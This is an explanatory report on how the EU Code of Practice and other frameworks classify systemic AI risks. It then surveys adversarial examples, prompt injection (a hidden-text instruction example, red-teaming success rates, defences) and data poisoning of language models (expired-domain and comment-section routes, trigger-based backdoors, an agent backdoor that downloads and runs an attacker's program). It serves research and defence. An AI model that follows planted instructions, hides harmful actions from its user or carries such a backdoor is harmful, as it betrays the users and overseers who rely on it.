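Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act objected on legal grounds. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) told the Commission that they had never intended the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary. They accused the drafters of confusing the question of which models belong in the systemic-risk class with the question of which risks the providers of those models must assess. A model's classification depends on its capabilities or reach, but they thought its provider must assess any risk to health, safety, security, rights or society.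 They also cited EU court rulings that lawmakers cannot leave others to write a law's essential rules.

The distinction between the two questions is useful, but the Act's text does not fully support Benifei and colleagues' answer to the second. Whatever the negotiators intended, the definition they agreed to begins by requiring that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Benifei and colleagues quote the part that lists fundamental rights but leave out this requirement.

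A separate letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), pointed out that under the third draft, outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified. If a provider wrongly left out discrimination, the assessors would not be required to check for the omission.

### Three readings of "specific"

Much therefore depends on what "specific" means. Hacker and colleagues find three possible readings:

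- On a category reading, a kind of risk counts only if the most advanced models have it and others do not. Older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation, so this reading would exclude many of the risks that lawmakers had in mind.
- On a level reading, a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.
- On a presence reading, a risk counts if it comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, including ordinary ones such as writing text. Discrimination and false information would then qualify easily.

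Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the law is best read as referring to a model's level of capability. Recital 110 describes systemic risk as increasing with capabilities, which implies that the degree of capability matters. The Act also identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if the ability to produce text were enough.

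Here is an example of the level reading, with invented numbers. Suppose older models give criminals a 1% chance each year of causing €1 billion in damage, and a new model raises the chance to 5%. The expected annual loss rises from €10 million to €50 million, so the risk is specific to the new model. Suppose also that both old and new models cause employers to reject 100,000 qualified applicants a year. That harm may well be worse, but it is not specific to the new model, because the new model has not increased it.

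This makes some sense, because restricting a new model achieves little if people can do the same damage with one that is already available. But the result depends on which older model is used for comparison. If each generation raises a risk by 10%, no single increase looks significant, but the risk grows by 61% over five generations. The level reading needs a fixed starting point, which the Act does not provide.

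Hacker and colleagues applied the definition to three disputed risks. The evidence on discrimination was mixed. Some training methods reduce a model's explicit bias, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in at least two families of models. Hacker and colleagues concluded that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. The argument about wide use is weaker than it looks, because the Act treats reach separately from capability, and a cheap, less advanced model may have more users than an expensive one.

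False information was harder to classify as a systemic risk, because more advanced models invent facts less often. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which the rate fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the argument depends on the direction of the change. The harm could still grow if newer models' errors are more convincing. At those two rates, people would have to be about 38% more likely to act on a false answer to cancel out the improvement. Nobody knows whether they are, so Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to counting false information as systemic.

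They were more confident about environmental damage, since larger models generally use more energy and water. This is also debatable under the Act's wording, because the damage comes from the resources a model consumes. A provider that ran an equally capable model on half the electricity would halve the damage.

### The moving frontier and the market test

The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, so an older model can drop out of the class when newer ones surpass it, even though its users and dangers stay the same. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". They add that when progress slows and many models perform about equally well, it is unclear which are the most advanced.

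Some serious harms come from AI models that don't match the best ones at anything. Hacker and colleagues mention apps that use ordinary image models to produce fake nude pictures of real people. Such an app can harm a great many people.

They propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the decision about whom to regulate. The law could recognise that smaller models pose systemic risks and still impose the heaviest duties only above a certain level of computation, capability or company size. Lawmakers could justify that limit by cost or ease of enforcement, without claiming that everything below it is safe. The Digital Services Act already works roughly this way. A platform with 45 million users stays in its class even if a technically better competitor appears.

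The remaining dispute is about the requirement that a risk have a significant impact on the EU market. If this means an economic impact, a provider would have to show how discrimination or damaged elections affect trade. This may not be difficult for discrimination, since biased hiring keeps capable people out of suitable jobs and biased credit scoring keeps capital from sound borrowers. The harm from a lie that ruins one person's reputation, or from a gradual loss of trust in elections, is harder to measure in money.

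Hacker and colleagues prefer to see the market as created by law, with fundamental rights among its rules, so that a serious violation of rights is itself an effect on the market. They would eventually drop the requirement that a systemic risk affect the market. Their best evidence that the EU could do this is the Digital Services Act, which has no such requirement even though it is based on the same internal-market article of the EU treaties as the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

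### The case for a short list

The drafters' main argument for restraint was proportionality. They explained in the European Commission's third draft that a measure should be suitable for its purpose, necessary, and no more burdensome than the purpose justifies. Each extra risk adds work. Under the safety chapter, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time to design, run and analyse tests for most risks and evaluation methods. At that minimum, one evaluation for each of the four specified risks would take 80 working days, and adding a dozen risks from the appendix's examples would bring the total to 320. Teams can work in parallel, but few people understand both AI testing and a field such as election law.

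A short list also makes measurement easier. For each specified risk, a signatory must define measurable levels of capability, called risk tiers, that determine when stronger safeguards become necessary. This suits cyber offence, because testers can give a model progressively harder systems to break into. It suits discrimination poorly, because discrimination is a tendency, and a more capable model may discriminate more, less or to the same degree. That is a better reason to use a different kind of threshold, such as the largest acceptable difference in error rates between groups, than to leave discrimination out. The final Code allows other criteria for risks that are not on the specified list.

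The chairs of the groups that wrote the chapter also assumed that the obligations would reach only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the final text, they urged the Commission to keep the number in that range by raising the computation threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest their classification, or considering thresholds based on capabilities. They also asked it to say clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier models.

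This assumption supports demanding rules but does little to justify a short list, because a dozen of the richest technology companies could afford to assess discrimination as well. The argument for a short list would be stronger if hundreds of models were covered, as some forecasts suggest, and smaller firms had to do the same work. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected to the choice of compulsory risks in both the first and third drafts. It wanted the Code to be updated regularly so that companies could concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict technology years ahead. Even a short list may therefore contain the wrong risks for some of the people who have to use it.

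### Where official taxonomies place the four threats

Other official taxonomies divide systemic risks differently. The Digital Services Act has no general definition of systemic risk, but its Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. The Act affects AI models only when such a platform or search engine uses them.

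The International AI Safety Report 2026 classifies cyberattacks and manipulation as misuse. It uses "systemic risks" only for broad social effects, namely labour market disruption and loss of human autonomy.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

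| Threat | EU Code of Practice | Digital Services Act | International AI Safety Report 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | A source of risk: "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" | No category, but platforms must consider deliberate manipulation of their service | No category of its own | No category |
| Data poisoning | Not in Appendix 1; appears in checks on training data | No category | No category of its own | No category |
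| Exploit generation | Specified risk, under cyber offence | No category | Misuse, under cyberattacks | Only if the model takes part in a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the harm is large enough |
| Disinformation | Specified risk, if it amounts to harmful manipulation | Civic discourse and elections, or public health | Misuse, under influence and manipulation | No category |

None of the four lists has a category for attacks on AI itself. They classify harms to people, and a tricked or poisoned model is a step towards such a harm. The omission is consistent with that approach, but it means a security team cannot use any of the lists as a checklist.

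California's treatment of exploits is narrow. If a criminal has a model write an exploit and then carries out the attack himself, the case seems to fall outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion, because a human directed the attack. The Code covers that case because its test is whether the model enabled the attack. However, California's numbers give companies a clearer idea of what counts as severe than the Code's phrase "significant impact" does.

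The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act overlap most on disinformation. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties through the platform's risk assessment, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform assesses the model and its recommendation system together. A false answer from a chatbot reaches one user, but a recommendation system can show it to millions, and separate assessments could both miss this.

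### What the placement changes in practice

The Code's requirements are strictest for exploit generation. Even a provider that considers its model useless to hackers must assess the risk and set measurable tiers for it. For discrimination or privacy, a provider can decide that the risk is not systemic and stop there. If it decides the risk is systemic, it must normally set tiers too, but may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable.

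Whether false content counts as harmful manipulation depends largely on its scale and purpose. A disinformation campaign that uses a model to write personalised lies for millions of voters clearly counts, but a model error that gives a candidate someone else's criminal record does not, because nobody is strategically distorting anything. The Code's first draft included misinformation, which can be unintentional, so it would have covered such errors if they occurred on a large scale. The final Code treats a model's tendency to hallucinate only as a source of risk and leaves each provider to decide whether the resulting harm is systemic.

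Adversarial attacks matter under the Code mainly as a way around safeguards. Signatories must make their safety measures robust against attempts to bypass them. If a crafted prompt makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the provider must treat it as part of a specified risk. If hidden instructions in an email make an AI office assistant send out a client list, the attack may be just as easy, but the resulting harm is not among the four specified risks. Most of the chapter's duties would apply only if the provider identified the harm to privacy as systemic.

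Data poisoning has the weakest position in the Code. The safety chapter mentions reviewing training data for signs of poisoning as one example of how providers might gather information. Its security measures also include checks for tampering, listed under insider threats. These checks would also help against outsiders, such as an attacker who plants insecure code in a public dataset. But a model is exempt from all the security measures if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because few people would steal a model when a better one is free, but not for poisoning. Thousands of companies might use a coding model slightly worse than the best free one, and the attacker's insecure code would harm them as much as if the model were the best in the world.

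## Adversarial attacks on models in use

The Code of Practice treats adversarial attacks mainly as ways to get around a provider's safeguards. Security researchers take a broader view. They developed much of the theory on programs far simpler than today's models, such as spam filters and image classifiers.

### Changes too small to see

An image classifier gives a picture a label, such as "panda". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely visible change to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the classifier's error. The same change could fool another network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

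*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, a work from 2022, gives the usual formal statement. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

- x is the original input, written as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel.
- y is the correct label.
- θ stands for the model's weights, which the attacker cannot change.
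- δ is a list as long as x, holding the amount to add to each number.
- L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. In training, the provider adjusts θ to make L small. Here the attacker adjusts the picture to make L large.
- ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, and p sets the way to measure it. With p = 2, the size is ordinary straight-line distance. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number.
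- ε is the limit on that size. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and p = ∞, then ε = 8 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8.

A variant of the problem asks for the smallest δ that changes the label at all.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes can have large effects because neural networks behave too much like weighted sums. For example, a simplified classifier might multiply each of the 150,528 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. An attacker who raises each value that has a positive weight by 0.01, and lowers each of the others by 0.01, moves the total by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.04.

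A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but the attacker can treat it as one in the neighbourhood of a given picture:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how steeply the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change. Later methods take many small steps of this kind and bring the result back within the limit after each one.

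Theorists are still working to explain why small adversarial changes to an input can fool a model. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) finds that most convolutional networks, a standard type of image network, have this weakness. One explanation is that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot perceive.

Real attackers often use simple methods rather than mathematical ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial program that detects fake login pages. Among 4,600 pages that the program had marked as uncertain, the study found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The attackers had no reason to keep their changes below some limit ε, as long as a hurried victim still took the page for the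 real one.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Text is harder to alter invisibly than a picture, because swapping one word can change the meaning, but an attacker can misdirect a language model without hiding the change. The model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, so anyone who can add to that text can try adding instructions. This attack is called prompt injection, a term that the independent researcher Simon Willison coined in 2022, according to VentureBeat.

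Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to one behind an old attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a web form that expects a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the database commands and data separately, but a language model receives both in a single stream. Providers can mark where each part of the stream begins and train the model to give the developer's instructions priority, but that priority is a learned tendency and sometimes fails.

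In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's instructions. A jailbreak is a direct attack that aims to get past restrictions on what the model may produce. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read, and the user is often the victim.

The attacker's problem now looks different:

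maximise P(B | s, u, a) over all a in A

Here s is the developer's instructions, u is the user's request and a is the attacker's text. A is the set of texts the attacker can get in front of the model, such as anything that fits in a product review. B is the set of outcomes the attacker wants, and P is the probability that the model produces one of them. Instead of a limit on the size of a change, the attacker now faces limits on where they can write and what the model can do, and the product's maker has some control over both.

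For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The page's author has added an instruction for AI assistants to mention marmalade, in white letters on a white background. The model writes a command to fetch the page, and the surrounding software pastes the page's text, including the hidden instruction, into the model's input. The model then predicts an answer from all of its input. If its training works as intended, it treats the instruction as part of the page rather than a request to follow, and summarises the recipe. If not, the summary mentions marmalade, and the user, who never saw the instruction, assumes that marmalade is in the recipe.

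The harm an attack can cause depends on what else the assistant can do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed, and an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks on AI. Security teams can use it as a checklist, unlike the official lists of systemic risks. It covers predictive AI, such as image classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as language models, and sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

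The stage is either training, when an attacker may tamper with the data, or deployment, when the model is in use.

For generative AI, the taxonomy recognises four goals:

- An availability attack stops other people from using the system properly, for example by making it carry out a long task before it answers.
- An integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants, such as a false summary.
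- A privacy attack extracts information that the system should protect, such as a user's emails or the developer's instructions.
- A misuse attack gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output. This goal does not appear in the scheme for predictive AI.

Access means what an attacker can control, which may include queries sent to the model, resources it will read, its training data or its weights. Anyone can modify the weights of an open-weight model.

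Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges from complete, in white-box attacks, to almost none, in black-box attacks, where they can only observe its answers. Computing the gradient ∇ₓL requires white-box knowledge, but a black-box attacker targeting an image classifier can often estimate what they need from fewer than 1,000 queries. White-box tests still help defenders because they show how a system performs in the worst case.

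| Attack at the deployment stage | Goal | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a picture | Integrity | The input, and sometimes queries | White-box for the gradient method, black-box for others |
| Direct prompt injection | Any of the four | Queries | Often black-box |
| Indirect prompt injection | Availability, integrity or privacy | A resource that the model reads | Often black-box |

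The hidden line about marmalade is an integrity attack through control of a resource, and it is black-box if the page's author knows nothing about the assistant. A similar line that made the assistant forward emails would be a privacy attack, but its classification would otherwise be the same. One technique can therefore appear under several goals. The taxonomy includes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, since that depends on the use.

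### How often injected instructions work

Much of the public evidence comes from red-teaming competitions, which award prizes for making models misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. The overall average was 12.7%, which must be based on a different count from those totals, because 62,000 is only 3.4% of 1.8 million. The gap between indirect and direct attacks is probably more reliable than either rate. The gap was wider for attacks meant to trigger a forbidden action, at 36.8% against 4.2%.

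A later competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, focused on indirect attacks. The UK AI Security Institute co-sponsored it and helped design the scenarios, and staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation co-authored the paper on the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

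Each scenario placed an agent in the middle of an ordinary task, such as sorting email, fixing code or approving bookings on a screen. The participant could insert text in one place that an outsider might plausibly control. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and an automated judge scored the reply.

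People succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the rates, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between scores on a hard science test and the success of attacks was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The provider's training methods seemed to matter more.

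Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates also include beginners' failed experiments, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average. When the researchers replayed attacks that had worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, so an attacker who has found a working text has much better odds than 0.5%.

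Newer models resist attacks better. System cards are documents in which providers report their tests of a model. One from Anthropic and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both include results from tests that Gray Swan ran with a set of about 1,800 attacks selected from its competitions. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

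| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not stated | not stated | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated | not stated | 27.0% |

The comparison between companies is approximate because the sets of attacks differed slightly, and so did the safeguards. Anthropic had its general filters on but not its special protections against prompt injection. The general filters sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, although this hardly affected the result. OpenAI had safeguards enabled.

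Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, each with a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 5, with p = 0.4% and k = 15, that gives about 5.8%, while the measured figure was 4.8%. This suggests that the weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios. Fable 5.1's results fit that pattern. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through its screen, but in 0.3% of coding cases and in none where it used other tools. The average of 1.0% therefore understates the risk for a company that wants an agent to click through websites.

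### Training and filtering

Adversarial training uses attacks as lessons. The provider generates adversarial inputs, attaches the correct answers and trains the model on them:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the problem the attacker solves, and the provider then looks for weights that keep even the worst result small. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of this method to reduce a network's errors on pictures of handwritten digits. The method takes a lot of computation because the provider has to keep generating new attacks, and it often makes an image classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

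OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used it to train its language model GPT-6 Astra to resist planted instructions while still completing the user's task. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that direct attacks already succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against Sol.

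With randomised smoothing, researchers can prove for some pictures that no change below a certain size would alter the classification. Software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes the most common label. This method doesn't carry over well to prompt injection, because a planted instruction has no natural size for a proof to limit.

Filters work outside the main model. An input filter checks web pages and emails for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and an output filter checks the model's replies or commands. Anthropic combines the two in its coding product, so an attack has to get past both. If each filter missed 5% of attacks independently, 0.25% would get through. But if the same wording got past both, the figure could be as high as 5%. Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters built on language models may fail on the same inputs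 as the models they guard. Filters also block some legitimate work, and stricter filters block more of it.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

Because no training method or filter stops every attack, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing a product on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious text may follow the instructions in that text. Dziemian and colleagues also call for building defences into the design of the whole system.

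One such design separates privileges. A model with no tools reads the untrusted page, and another model, which can use tools, never receives it. The reading model may pass on only certain kinds of answer, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. If the assistant needs a soup's cooking time, the model with tools receives "40 minutes" but not the hidden line. The attacker could still make the reading model report the wrong time, so the design protects the user's email better than it protects the accuracy of the answer. It also works poorly for open-ended tasks, because a summary can't be reduced to a number.

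A simpler measure is to give the agent fewer tools. An assistant that can read email but not send messages or open web addresses has no obvious way to leak what it reads. The user loses some convenience, but the protection does not depend on recognising an attack.

Products can also ask for confirmation before risky actions. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With a policy on when to seek approval, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%. These tests did not focus on planted instructions. Confirmation also works only if the user understands the request, and Willison has objected, VentureBeat reports, that it is unfair to expect people who aren't programmers to spot suspicious actions. Logs of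 everything the agent did don't easily solve this, because they are often too long for anyone to check.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A defence can do well in a test simply because the attackers had never encountered it. A filter might stop 99% of 1,000 recorded attacks, but someone who sees that an attack has failed can change it and try again. If each new version has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. The filter's owner therefore needs to know how it performs against people who adapt to it.

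Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences for image models that looked strong against weak attacks but soon failed against better ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences for language models also failed to stop attacks tailored to each one. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence try hard to break it, but acknowledge that this takes time and that researchers often do it poorly.

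The figures in the two system cards have this weakness to different degrees. Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks. According to Anthropic, models that took part in the competitions tend to do worse on it because people tailored their attacks to those models, so Anthropic reports results only for models that did not take part. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1's score of 1.0% comes from attacks that nobody had tailored to it.

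OpenAI's internal test relies on GPT-Red, which was also used to train Astra. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, whereas Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%. Part of the gap is likely because Astra resists GPT-Red better than attackers it was not trained against, but the scenarios also differ, so the gap does not prove this.

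OpenAI's jailbreak tests address this problem more directly. Half of the prompts in the fixed sets come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. In another test, automated attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. For prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, so that people can tailor attacks to a model while it is still in use.

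## Data poisoning

Poisoning the training data changes the model itself, and with it every product built on the model, whereas a prompt injection affects only the conversations in which a model reads it. But the attacker has much less control. They may have to act months before the model exists, without knowing which documents the provider will keep or how later training will change what the model learned from them.

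### Where attackers can reach the data

Most pre-training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this. The first targets image datasets that are only lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainers look at the images once, but each developer downloads them again later. If a domain on the list has expired, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. The second targets datasets that take a periodic copy of Wikipedia. Someone who edits an article just before the copy gets the edit into the dataset, even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later.

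The comment sections of ordinary websites offer a wider way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data:

0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (the extracted text includes them) × 0.055 (the page survives filtering) ≈ 0.0013

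At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. If the attacker skipped such pages, about 6,300 comments would be enough, provided the websites' spam controls let them through. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, so they could not measure how many the spam controls would stop.

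Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but the datasets are much smaller, so an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples. Providers get some of this data from public collections, contractors and users' conversations. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a certain phrase.

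Attackers can also poison human feedback. Raters compare two answers and choose the better one, and the provider trains the model to produce answers like the ones they chose. A dishonest rater could choose the harmful answer whenever a particular phrase appears in the question.

An attacker can also tamper with a software package that loads the training data, or publish a model that already has the harmful behaviour in it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, classes the spread of compromised files through downloads as a supply-chain attack, separate from data poisoning.

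### Three kinds of damage

Some attacks make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. A higher perplexity on clean text means a worse model. They found that the damage approximately follows a power law:

(perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

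Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues proved that if the model's error changed smoothly with the poisoned share, a would normally be 2, so a tenfold cut in poison would reduce the damage a hundredfold. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with the model's size and the length of training. In their theory, the exponent can fall below 2 when much of what there is to learn comes from a few rare examples. With an exponent of 1.5, the same cut would reduce the damage by a factor of only about 32. Still, this kind of attack needs a larger share of the data than a targeted one, and the provider has a good chance of noticing it in routine quality tests.

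Other attacks change a model's answers to chosen questions, for instance by making it recommend a useless medicine. The model otherwise behaves the same, so a tester will notice only if they ask about the right subject.

A backdoor is even harder to find. It is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase or a certain date, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees the model behave normally.

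### The attacker's problem

All three attacks can use the same formal statement, which Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, set out for backdoors:

choose S ⊆ P with |S| = k to maximise R(S)

- P is the pool of poisoned examples the attacker could use.
- S is the set the attacker actually adds, and k is its size.
- R(S) is the attack's success after the provider trains a model on the clean data and S together. For a backdoor, it is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a changed answer, it could be the share of relevant questions that the model answers falsely.

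An attacker who wants to stay hidden also needs the model to behave normally on everything else.

Calculating R(S) takes a lot of computation because each candidate set requires a new round of training, and there are about 10^21 ways to choose 9 examples from a pool of 900. Scoring the examples one at a time takes less, but the scores can be misleading because two strong examples may have the same effect on the model, so using both adds little.

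Which poisoned examples an attacker uses matters a great deal. In three tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, Muhamed and colleagues varied the examples but kept their number fixed, and the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. They then trained a small model on the results of a few hundred fine-tuning runs to predict which sets would work, and tested only the most promising ones. This beat the best one-at-a-time methods by an average of 30 percentage points. A provider that tests its defences with randomly chosen poison may therefore greatly overestimate them. Choosing examples this way probably helps attackers most in fine-tuning, because somebody who plants text on the web cannot rehearse a whole pre-training run hundreds of times or decide which of their documents survive filtering.

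### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, 0.1% is billions of poisoned tokens, so large models seemed fairly safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

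The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and gave some of the smaller models half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

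With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The poisoned share of the data was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens each = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the largest

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it, probably because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

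The main limit of the finding is that the backdoor only made the model write gibberish, which is a nuisance, and Anthropic restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training, so the experiment does not show whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that commercial models go through. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

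The models were also small. If 250 documents were still enough to poison a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, the attacker would need to control only one token in 40 million, but the experiment included no model trained on nearly that much data.

### Backdoors that take actions

Follow-up work tested a more dangerous behaviour in smaller models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to train them as agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

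One of the two triggers tested was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could easily occur on Anthropic's own computers, so the attacker would not have to do anything after training.

The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, after all its clean training. The training set had 100 billion tokens.

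| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | Trigger | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 100 million | Rare string | 10.5% (average of three runs) |
| 500,000 | 100 million | File path | 92.7% (average of three runs) |

Measuring success over 32 tries favours the attacker, but it is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly. On a single try, the success rate falls from 92.7% to 50.9%.

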